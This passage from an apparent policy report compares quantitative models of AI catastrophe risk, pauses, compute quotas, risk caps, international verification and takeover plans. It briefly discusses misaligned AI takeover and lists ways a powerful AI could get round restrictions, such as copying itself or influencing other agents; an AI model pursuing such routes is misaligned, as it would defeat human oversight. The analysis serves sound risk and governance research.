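Gan found a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research can go just as fast with 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research gets the other 87.5%.

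At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The required productivity is higher than 0.57 mainly because resuming development brings back step hazard, which takes one more halving to offset.

The 13% loss understates the disruption, because customers get no service for 30 months. They lose so little of the five-year total because services are far more valuable later, when AI is more capable and compute more plentiful. Under full-speed development, the first five years are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two. Compute also keeps doubling every six months in the model, although a company with no paying customers for two and a half years might struggle to buy it.

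If better evidence let the regulator rule out productivity below the assumed value, the company would need only 7.5 months of learning. It could then give customers about 39% of its compute, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%. But the risk would be 8% instead of 2%, because the company would no longer be preparing for lower productivity.

#### Early or late

The value of one more month of pause is

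**m × A − w**

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard of the model in use. This is McAleese's trade in a different form. At the start of takeoff, with the usual safety share, it equals 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. The value falls as development proceeds and becomes negative after month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent.

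The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view, preferring extra time late in takeoff because smarter AI could then help with alignment and governance, and going too fast would be more dangerous. Gan tested the idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff. The best time for a 12-month pause was still the beginning. It moved substantially, to month 9.2, only when half of early knowledge also became obsolete, and even then waiting lowered the risk only from 30% to 27%.

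Losing knowledge matters more for keeping the promises. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff, the policy of learning first needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, and 1.07 is above the assumed value. A late pause can't undo a breach of the cap that happened before the pause began.

### Six rules, and what happens if safety research is weaker

Gan compares six rules, most taken from the AI Futures Project's proposals. Each rule delays some level of capability by a year, except the safety quota, which causes no delay. The last three columns show how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% at full speed. A minus sign means the rule raises the risk.

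| Rule | What it requires | Assumed productivity | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quotas | Minimum shares for safety research and customers | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | Capability research stops and its compute goes to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Safety quota | Some compute moves from customers to safety | 29.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Pause without safety research | All compute serves customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
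| Risk cap | The company slows down when it reaches the cap | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 |
| Model lag | AI research may use only older models | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 |

Compute quotas rank first at the assumed productivity of safety research. At half that productivity, the pause with safety research does as well as the quotas, and at a quarter it does clearly better. As productivity falls, the risk cap and the model lag go from slightly helpful to harmful. Both let development run fast at first and slow it near the end, when every extra month exposes people to very capable AI. If research removes little of the danger, those extra months add more risk than they remove.

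If safety research has no effect, compute quotas raise the risk too, by about 5 points, because a slower company spends more time at every level of capability. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the early model is fairly safe to keep in use and compute grows during the pause, so the company then moves through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If sudden progress is disproportionately dangerous, the unused compute could make the pause harmful. Bostrom also lists this among the ways a pause can backfire.

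#### Does the cap deserve its low rank?

The cap's result depends heavily on how a company complies. In this comparison, the company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. That leaves a 64.5% chance of catastrophe. A company that learns first meets the same cap and deadline with a 2% chance. The cap ranks low here because the company waits until the last moment to slow down, so its rank doesn't show that caps in general work poorly.

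The cap ranks first under some other assumptions. If a given share of compute produces more safety research as total compute grows, the cap lowers the risk by 73.7 points, more than any other rule. It also ranks first if the productivity of safety research triples as AI improves. Across Gan's ten versions of the safety technology, the cap ranks anywhere from first to last, while compute quotas and the pause with safety research lower the risk in every version.

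Whether the cap raises or lowers risk can depend on what the modeller holds constant. The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75% for every level of productivity, which means assuming that AI is inherently less dangerous when safety research is less productive. If research is half as productive but AI is just as dangerous, the full-speed risk is 93.5%, and the original cap lowers it to 88.1%. If the full-speed risk is instead held at 75%, the same cap raises it to 81.6%. The cap breaks the deadline in both cases, with a delay of about 33 months in the first and 25 months in the second.

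The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk cap the best of its options, partly because a cap would reward a company for withdrawing an AI system caught misbehaving, paying for better monitoring or choosing a safer but less efficient design. The equations leave out these measures, so in the model a company can lower the hazard only through safety knowledge and slower progress. But the calculation also assumes that assessors can measure the hazard exactly, and the group expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates. Auditors can more easily check whether a company has met a compute quota by spending 25% of its compute on safety research and publishing the results.

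### When companies compete

The comparison of the six rules assumes that companies follow them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies develop AI when each chooses its own pace. In the model, a catastrophe from any company's AI destroys all the companies, but a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard if every company took one month longer. A common rule that maximizes the companies' joint payoff slows development until *V* is down to *r*, the monthly discount rate. Competing companies stop slowing down much sooner, when *V* equals

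**N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π**

*N* is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. *r* is multiplied by *N* because each company bears only its share of the danger it adds. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% and half the value in the prize, the total is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

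In the model, competing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, complete takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% risk. A common limit on research would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If a foreign rival is a year behind, the limit may delay takeoff by at most a year. The best share is then 7.7% and the risk is 47%, so most of the benefit of coordination is lost.

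If only one company adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of the one achieved when every company follows the same limit.

Gan chose κ so that competing companies would spend exactly 50% on research. The model therefore can't be used to test whether competition explains their speed. When the full-speed risk is lowered from 75% to 25%, the prize's share of the gap between racing and coordination, averaged over two ways of calculating that share, falls from 65% to 44%.

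Competition also weakens rules that don't limit speed. If every company has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. The White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in this model they still have an incentive to race. The model doesn't estimate how well the controls would work.

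The gap in risk between racing and a common rule widens when safety research is less productive. If it is three quarters as productive as assumed, racing companies put 95% of compute into capability research and face an 89% risk, compared with 7.4% under a common rule. But if safety research didn't reduce risk at all, delay would only increase exposure to it, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

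### When a rival country keeps going

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the model and finds that a country that held its companies to the 0.06% share would fall behind the rival after about 14 months. The rival starts six months behind, learns half as much about safety as the leader, and advances by doing its own research and copying the leader. Copying supplies 81% of its progress at first but helps less as the rival catches up, so if the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

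Including a rival country changes how the rules rank. With both countries at full speed, the worldwide chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader adopts the risk cap, its own AI becomes less dangerous, but the worldwide risk rises to 97%. If it adopts the model lag instead, the worldwide risk is 87%. Both rules hold the leader back at high levels of capability, which gives the less careful rival time to reach those levels too. Compute quotas that give 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety lower the worldwide risk to 41%.

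Both countries could pause together instead. A 24-month joint pause with continued safety research lowers the worldwide risk to 7% if the first country to finish takeoff can end the danger from the other's AI. If the rival has to complete its own takeoff, the same pause leaves it at 79%. The choice between these two rules affects the risk more here than the length of the pause does, and Gan acknowledges that the more favourable rule is a substantive assumption, not a result.

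#### Why an agreement weakens

Compute keeps growing during a joint pause, so the later a trailing country secretly resumes development, the faster it can catch up. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability level if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two. The visible capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less time to discover a breach and respond.

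To deter cheating, inspectors have to be likely enough to find it within that window, *w*. If they make *m* findings a month on average while somebody is cheating, deterrence requires

**m ≥ ξ ÷ w**

where ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. In Gan's example ξ is 0.383, so the first month of the pause requires 0.032 findings a month. That gives only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. It is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but 68% of attempts would still succeed.

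Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, that limits inspections to 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window becomes shorter than that at month 18.9, and cooperation then stops being worthwhile.

| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
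| Responding to a breach takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

These dates matter for long pauses such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan. The window shrinks because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped compute growth would keep it open. The exact months are much less reliable, because they depend on how much governments value survival and strategic control, and Gan chose those values without evidence.

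The example also assumes that governments see a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80% in the rest of the scenario. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting after a breach than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

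## Testing whether the model's structure decides the answer

Gan's risk cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points in the one-country model and raises it by 17 percentage points in the two-country model. A modeller could not have found this reversal by changing the numbers in the one-country model, because that model has no rival. Before trusting a ranking of interventions, a modeller has to test whether it holds under a different model structure.

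### A three-stage test

1. Change one input at a time over its plausible range and hold the others fixed. This identifies the inputs that matter most and gives their break-even values.
2. Change all the inputs at once in a Monte Carlo simulation. This finds combinations of inputs that reverse the ranking and estimates how often they occur.
3. Build a model with a different structure, give it the same inputs, and compare the two rankings.

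Neither of the first two stages can reveal a missing part, because a quantity that isn't in the equations has no effect in any run. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a rocket that Alice has aimed at the Moon. Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. If their model treats the Moon as stationary, they can simulate a million launches at different speeds and every well-aimed rocket will land. To test Bob's objection, they have to add the Moon's motion. They also need its diameter, since a slightly late rocket might still hit.

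The third stage reveals an omission only if somebody thinks to correct it. It works best when the second model differs from the first in only one respect, because otherwise the modeller can't tell which difference changed the result. Examples include replacing the superexponential curve in the AI 2027 model with steady growth, or replacing Cook and Corlouer's S-curve with a straight line.

### Six steps in two directions

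Someone who answers "fairly likely" to six questions can end up with a risk of about 10% or about 90%, depending on which six questions the modeller asks. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has a 0.68 chance of going wrong once the earlier ones have, the risk is 0.68⁶, or about 10%. Carlsmith's argument has this form. If safety instead requires six things to go right, each with the same 0.68 chance, the chance of safety is about 10% and the risk is about 90%.

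The table shows how many percentage points of risk different improvements remove.

| Improvement | All six must go wrong for catastrophe | All six must go right for safety |
|---|---|---|
| One step by 0.10 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Two steps by 0.10 each | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| All six steps by 0.10 each | 6.1 | 12.6 |
| One step made perfect | 9.9 | 4.7 |

A funder considering a single small grant would see no difference between the structures. With two grants, the total risk reduction is less than twice 1.45 in the first structure and more than twice 1.45 in the second. In the first, the grants are partial substitutes, because each leaves less risk for the other to remove. In the second, they are complements, because success at one step helps only if the others succeed too. The difference is largest for ambitious programmes. Completely blocking one step removes all the risk in the first structure but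 leaves a risk of about 85% in the second.

The first two stages of the test would not reveal this. If every step can vary between 0.48 and 0.88, the two structures give ranges of risk that don't overlap, from 1% to 46% in the first and from 54% to 99% in the second.

When the steps differ, the model's structure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a company's safety measures have a 90% chance of failing and a government's emergency controls have a 40% chance, independently of each other. If one working safeguard is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the risk is 36%. Cutting the government's failure rate by ten percentage points lowers the risk by nine points, while the same cut to the company's rate lowers it by four. If both safeguards have to work, the risk is 94%, and the same cut lowers it by only one point for the government and six for the company. With the same failure rates, the money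 should therefore go to the stronger safeguard in the first case and the weaker one in the second.

### Soares's reversal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that ruin from AGI is "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause it, so survival has many requirements. Writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

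His conditions for survival fall into three groups. First, the state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI to prevent a disaster, which includes a leading organization having enough time to align its system. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Third, the organization that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure and keep the technology from leaking.

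Soares called this a toy model and put no probabilities on the conditions. He also warned against simply multiplying their probabilities. Some conditions can replace others, since a very good technical solution might make global coordination less important. The conditions are also correlated, because a civilization competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. Listing more conditions could not push his estimate of the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence.

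Correlation between steps brings the two structures' risk estimates closer together. In the six-step example, suppose there is a 40% chance that humanity is competent, and that each step goes right with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.5 if it isn't. The average for each step is still 0.68, but the chance that all six go right rises from 10% to 30%, so the risk falls from 90% to 70%. The same kind of correlation among Carlsmith's steps would raise a 10% risk to 30%. A modeller who reverses a chain of steps should therefore also test what happens when the steps share a cause.

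One reader objected that Soares's list assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity, a premise that should have its own probability. Another pointed out that the list omits slow takeoff and the possibility that early accidents provoke a huge effort to prevent worse ones.

Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith doesn't come only from the model's structure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares put his own numbers into a version that condenses Carlsmith's six steps into three premises, covering feasibility by 2070, the difficulty of alignment, and the disempowerment of humanity. He gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's total for the same premises was about 5%.

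Soares thought even 77% was too low, partly because of what he called the multi-stage fallacy. This is the mistake of splitting a claim into stages, giving each a cautious probability, and multiplying them to get a very low probability for the whole claim. Someone who thinks every stage is likely may not notice that their probabilities together imply the conclusion is unlikely.

He also thought the chain missed some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's replies suggest two: a company might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. A chain gives the probability of only one route, so if there are others, its total is too low no matter how precisely the steps are estimated.

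### One survey and several averages

Bates, a health economist, looked for published models of AI risk that included probabilities and found eleven: Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused its structure. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* also uses that structure but replaces the single number at each step with a full distribution.

The distributions came from a 2022 survey of 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen called themselves experts. The survey questions covered Carlsmith's steps, but were conditional on AGI arriving and separated loss of control from deliberate misuse. Each of the simulation's 5,000 runs multiplied one random draw per step, as in the 2023 model, but the draws came from people's answers instead of fitted curves. Bates borrowed the method from a study of why nobody has detected alien civilizations.

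About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the typical answer to each question.

The headline estimate is low largely because Bates averaged the probabilities using the geometric mean of odds. Calculating this mean involves converting each probability to odds (25% becomes one to three), multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root for *n* probabilities, and converting the result back to a probability. It gives very small probabilities much more influence than a simple mean does. For 1% and 49%, the simple mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 9%.

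After readers asked for more detail, Bates also calculated the risk by multiplying each respondent's own answers:

| How the answers are combined | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person's answer for each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The choice of average changes the risk by a factor of six to eight, and keeping each person's answers together can nearly double it.

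One commenter used a bet to argue for the simple mean. A player tosses two coins, wins $80 if both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. At the simple mean of 25%, the bet gains $5 on average. At the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 9% chance, it appears to lose $11. The simple mean is correct, because a player who takes many such bets wins about a quarter of them.

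A funder comparing interventions is in the same position as the player. The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling several people's forecasts of one event, where it has performed well in tests. Bates thought either average was defensible and cared more about the spread of the results.

#### Objections to mixing answers

Like the 2023 model, this method treats the steps as independent. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the simulation picks between their answers separately at each step, the average is only 2.6%. Bates found some correlation in the survey but judged it too weak to overturn the result, and called the method's sensitivity to correlation the work's biggest limitation.

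The headline estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Almost everyone in the survey had given an overall risk above 1.6%, as had all 44 people in a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk. Bates argues that people are bad at combining uncertain probabilities in their heads. That may be true, but respondents may also know of routes to catastrophe that the chain omits.

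Bates acknowledged several flaws in the survey. Some respondents read the alignment question differently from others, and the survey didn't specify whether to assume that no other disaster would come first. Respondents couldn't give a range. Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so a person who answered 99.9% counted as more certain than one who answered 100%.

#### What the spread means for interventions

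Bates concluded that funders should pay to find out whether this is a low-risk or a high-risk world, starting with whether people could contain an AI that tried to take control. This assumes that the spread of answers describes facts that nobody can change. A commenter gave a possible counterexample, in which a quarter of experts say alignment will almost certainly succeed and three quarters say it will almost certainly fail. If alignment is either easy or impossible for everyone, more safety work changes little. But if it is easy for well-funded developers and impossible for careless ones, and the experts disagree about who will have the technology, a law restricting access could remove most of the risk. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a model has to represent who builds AI before it can show whether the law would help.

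### Turning the chain into a race

In a follow-up essay, Bates changed the structure. In Carlsmith's chain, alignment is either hard or not, but Bates allowed for the possibility that it is hard and researchers solve it in time. In the new model, the outcome depends on which happens first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a lasting totalitarian government.

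The dates came from the survey, in which the median for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on the question's wording, and the median for solving alignment was 2060. If these medians were right, alignment would be solved a few years too late. But people are uncertain about both dates, so alignment is solved first in some simulated futures.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. In it, the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and the solution is equally likely to come in 2045, 2060 or 2075. The solution comes first in three of the nine combinations, so it prevents the catastrophe a third of the time.

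In Bates's simulation, the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe also fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its average so that the change would come from the structure alone, which makes this a good example of the third stage of the test.

The 3.1-point reduction overstates how much safer people are in the race model, because some of the probability moved to other disasters. The reduction also depends on how the catastrophe and alignment dates are paired. In the invented example, if early catastrophe dates are always paired with early solution dates (a 2040 catastrophe with a 2045 solution, and so on), alignment is never solved first. Only about 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe, so pairing each respondent's own dates might have given a smaller reduction.

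The race model can evaluate interventions that the chain has no input for. In the invented example, solving alignment ten years sooner raises the chance that it comes before the catastrophe from a third to two thirds, and delaying the catastrophe by ten years has the same effect. In Bates's model, moving the arrival of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk. From this, Bates estimated with little confidence that each year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, which is a tenth of McAleese's guess.

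The race also makes the strong assumptions that a solution arrives all at once, removes the entire risk, and reaches every developer. It assumes that only time produces a solution, so a user can't estimate the effect of more money or more researchers. Bates also tried a version in which a reliable test for misalignment could lead governments to ban unsafe systems before anyone deployed them. The risk fell considerably further, but Bates presented this only as exploratory work.

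### Which parts a model needs

A modeller can find some of a model's missing parts before building it. Kovarik and colleagues propose writing down the argument under dispute and asking what a model must contain so that each premise could be true or false in it. They apply this to the claim that almost any goal leads to human extinction if a powerful enough AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

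The argument runs roughly as follows. People can't specify their values perfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to use the world's resources, people depend on those resources, and a powerful AI can get round any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive these conditions, each with an example of a model that fails it:

| Condition | A model that fails it |
|---|---|
| The designer tried to represent the real phenomenon with reasonable accuracy | Chess as a model of medieval war |
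| Human values are not basic building blocks of the model | An AI with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of fixed objects |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| The AI has some way round its restrictions | A model of Earth built in the game Minecraft |

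A model meets the last condition if it includes at least one of four things: other agents the AI can influence, the AI's ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physically part of its surroundings, or effects its designer didn't know about.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and each makes the model more complicated. A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the AI's best strategies in the model, which is the only condition the real world doesn't meet. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction risk from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, since the informative models may be too complex to solve and the direct experiment is too dangerous. They say it may still be possible to split the question into smaller ones that simpler models can answer.

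The models that compare interventions don't meet these conditions. GATE doesn't model extinction, and Gan's equations take the danger of each capability level as an input. The models can still be useful, because they were built to answer a different question. But a high risk in their output isn't evidence that the risk is real, because it comes from the user's inputs.

The same procedure works for arguments about policy. The case for delay, for instance, is that a slower pace gives researchers more time, that their work lowers the risk, and that no rival catches up first. To test this argument, a model must include research that builds up over time and a rival that responds. The four-world example includes neither, and Gan's one-country model includes only the research.

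### Separating ignorance from probability

If no model can calculate the risk from first principles, the inputs have to come from experts. A single probability doesn't show how much of an expert's answer reflects ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting two other numbers.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one side of six, so your Belief, in the technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance and disappears once you have seen every side.

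For AI risk, Lohn asks each expert to divide 100% among confidence that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), confidence that it won't (*N*), and ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the ordinary probability is *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*). An expert who says 25% might mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

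This can change what a disagreement is about. In one study, a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both could have the same Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics had far more confidence in the evidence against catastrophe. The groups would then learn more by discussing that evidence than the reasons for alarm. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups the extra questions.

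Combining experts brings back the problem of structure. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe:

| What the rest of their confidence means | Rule for combining | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

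Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what is left, while Yager's counts the conflict as ignorance. Both assume the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, a third method, similar to averaging, is more suitable. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange and varied results, and that people have more practice estimating probabilities.

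A risk estimate that ranges from 3% to 32% won't give a funder one answer from the formula for ranking interventions, but it may still be enough to choose between them. If one grant removes a tenth of the risk and another at the same price removes a twentieth, the first is better at both ends of the range. The range matters when an intervention would lose a fixed number of lives or amount of money, because the benefit might outweigh that loss at 32% but not at 3%. Even without the mathematics, policymakers can follow Lohn's recommendation and ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

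### In defence of simple structures

Adding every missing part would produce a model that few people could check. Bates had trouble fitting the race into Carlsmith's structure, called the result extremely inelegant, and listed ways in which the original was better. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the race includes an assumption about whether time or money limits alignment research, and that assumption could be wrong. Bates worried that the race might be simple, compelling and wrong.

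A short chain is also easy to criticize. Soares could replace three numbers and show exactly where he and Carlsmith disagreed, and readers could then question his premises. That would have been much harder in a model with hundreds of linked boxes. Bates noticed that people who publish estimates of AI risk often hint that their real model is too complicated to explain. Nobody can correct an unexplained model, so even a crude written one is more useful.

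Modellers can get some of the benefits of both by running several simple structures and weighting them, as one commenter on Bates's first essay suggested. Barrett and Baum proposed something similar for the gates they were unsure about. In the example of the two safeguards, let *q* be the probability that they back each other up, so that one working safeguard is enough, rather than cover different dangers. Cutting the company's failure rate by ten points removes 6 − 2*q* points of risk on average, and cutting the government's by the same amount removes 1 + 8*q*. These reductions are equal when *q* is 50%, so a funder should improve the government's safeguard if they think the two probably back each other up, and the company's if they think otherwise.

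## Using the results to choose grants and policies

Funders and strategists have used these models to set a budget or rank options, to find out what a disagreement depends on, to supply numbers to another model, and to persuade people. Most modellers hope to improve budgets and rankings, but the other uses are easier to document.

### Budgets and grants

Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published Davidson's takeoff report and ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It evidently thought the answers mattered, but this doesn't show which grants would have been different without them. Coefficient Giving now gives shorter timelines as one reason for spending much more. Its staff could have shortened their timelines because of Davidson's report, newer forecasts, or the improvements they saw in AI systems. To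 show that a model changed a grant, a funder would have to record what it planned before seeing the model's results and what it did afterwards.

Cook first intended his and Corlouer's spending model to guide funding for work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. That field had essentially one large funder. The published results concern existential risk from AI, which has more funders, so the single-funder assumption that Trammell criticized fits them less well. In his exchange with Trammell, Cook described the model's original purpose and the corrections he hoped to make, including a smaller total budget and shorter timelines. He did not mention any funder that had changed its spending.

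Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) has a more direct link to grants. Scott Alexander, who wrote it, contributed to AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown that the United States and China would agree on and verify. Verification would be much easier with equipment that lets each country monitor the other's data centres, and Alexander says he recently recommended grants to organizations developing it. He may have favoured this work before the plan existed, so it's unclear how much the plan influenced his recommendations.

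Kokotajlo gives enough detail for a rough estimate of what such grants could achieve. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains that the two countries could start without new equipment, by switching off the chips and sending inspectors to check that they stay off. Existing data centres would then stand idle for the six to 18 months it might take to set up monitoring. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Having the equipment ready would therefore avoid 0.3 to 3.6 months of idle time on average (5% of six months and 20% of 18). The estimate leaves out any increase in the chance of an agreement, which could easily matter more.

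### Numbers that pass from one model to another

According to Kokotajlo, the AI 2027 scenario and its supporting models developed together. A practice scenario, which the group mostly scrapped, used a simplified version of Davidson's takeoff model. The group used its compute forecast directly in the final scenario.

The timelines model was more loosely connected to the scenario, serving mostly as a check on a date the group had already chosen. Kokotajlo initially chose 2027 because it was his own median, based on various arguments and a very crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but the group kept 2027 because a rewrite would have taken a lot of work without changing the implications. The group would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 seem implausible. The errors that titotal found therefore did less damage to the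 scenario than a reader might expect. The model also gave the date less support than its detail suggested.

When models share an estimate, one guess can look like several. Cotra's comparisons with the brain set the default compute requirement in both Davidson's model and GATE. If her figure is too high, both models will give dates that are too late, and a funder won't find the error by comparing them. Gan's pacing models start from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so they can't confirm the risk estimates in it.

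### One set of estimates, two recommendations

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover under plans that need different amounts of political will. Plan A, a strong international agreement that allows ten years of safety work, has an estimated takeover risk of 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. Plan C relies on a leading company to use its lead of two to nine months, and Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with limited computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort and has an estimated risk of 75%.

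Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, with staff and leaders of AI companies playing a critical part. *The current bottleneck is political will* uses the same estimates to argue for political work. It cites the fall in risk from about 45% in Plan D to about 7% in Plan A as a measure of how much difference political will makes.

The numbers are compatible with both recommendations. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.38 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance of happening, researchers could achieve the same reduction by cutting the risk within Plan D from 45% to about 44%. The disagreement is therefore about whether it is easier to make an international agreement slightly more likely or a small safety team slightly more effective. It would help a funder more to know what each would cost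 than to have better estimates of the risk under Plan A (7%) and Plan D (45%).

A political campaign might also achieve less than the gap between the plans suggests. Countries that reach a strong agreement probably already have more careful companies and more competent regulators. Some of the 38-point difference may come from these conditions, just as careful companies made audits look effective in the earlier example.

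### How the AI Futures Project chose its plan

In July 2026 the group moved from forecasting to giving advice. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group considered five options, whose letters don't match Greenblatt's exactly:

| Plan | What the United States does |
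|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies automate AI research as fast as they can |
| C | Slows them by a few months while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slows them and also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotage |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown, with AI research open to the public |
| S | Agrees with China to shut down advanced AI development |

Calculations influenced several features of Plan A, including the length of the delay. Astral Codex Ten explains that inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that the group estimates a country secretly using these chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within roughly that time.

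Another was a requirement that the rival country be able to destroy any data centre built after the agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, which is close to the square-root relation in Gan's model. If the world had 100 times as much compute when the agreement collapsed, research would go about ten times as fast, and a takeoff that would have taken a year would take about five weeks.

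But the choice between the five plans came mainly from judgement. Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan S is that a shutdown probably wouldn't last and development would then resume at full speed. He would move towards Plan S if he were convinced that governments could keep a shutdown agreement for decades. He has asked many people what will be politically possible and doesn't think anybody knows. In the discussion of the launch post, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The authors also disagreed about whether companies should have to publish all their research or whether ordinary audits would be enough.

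#### What the exercises could test

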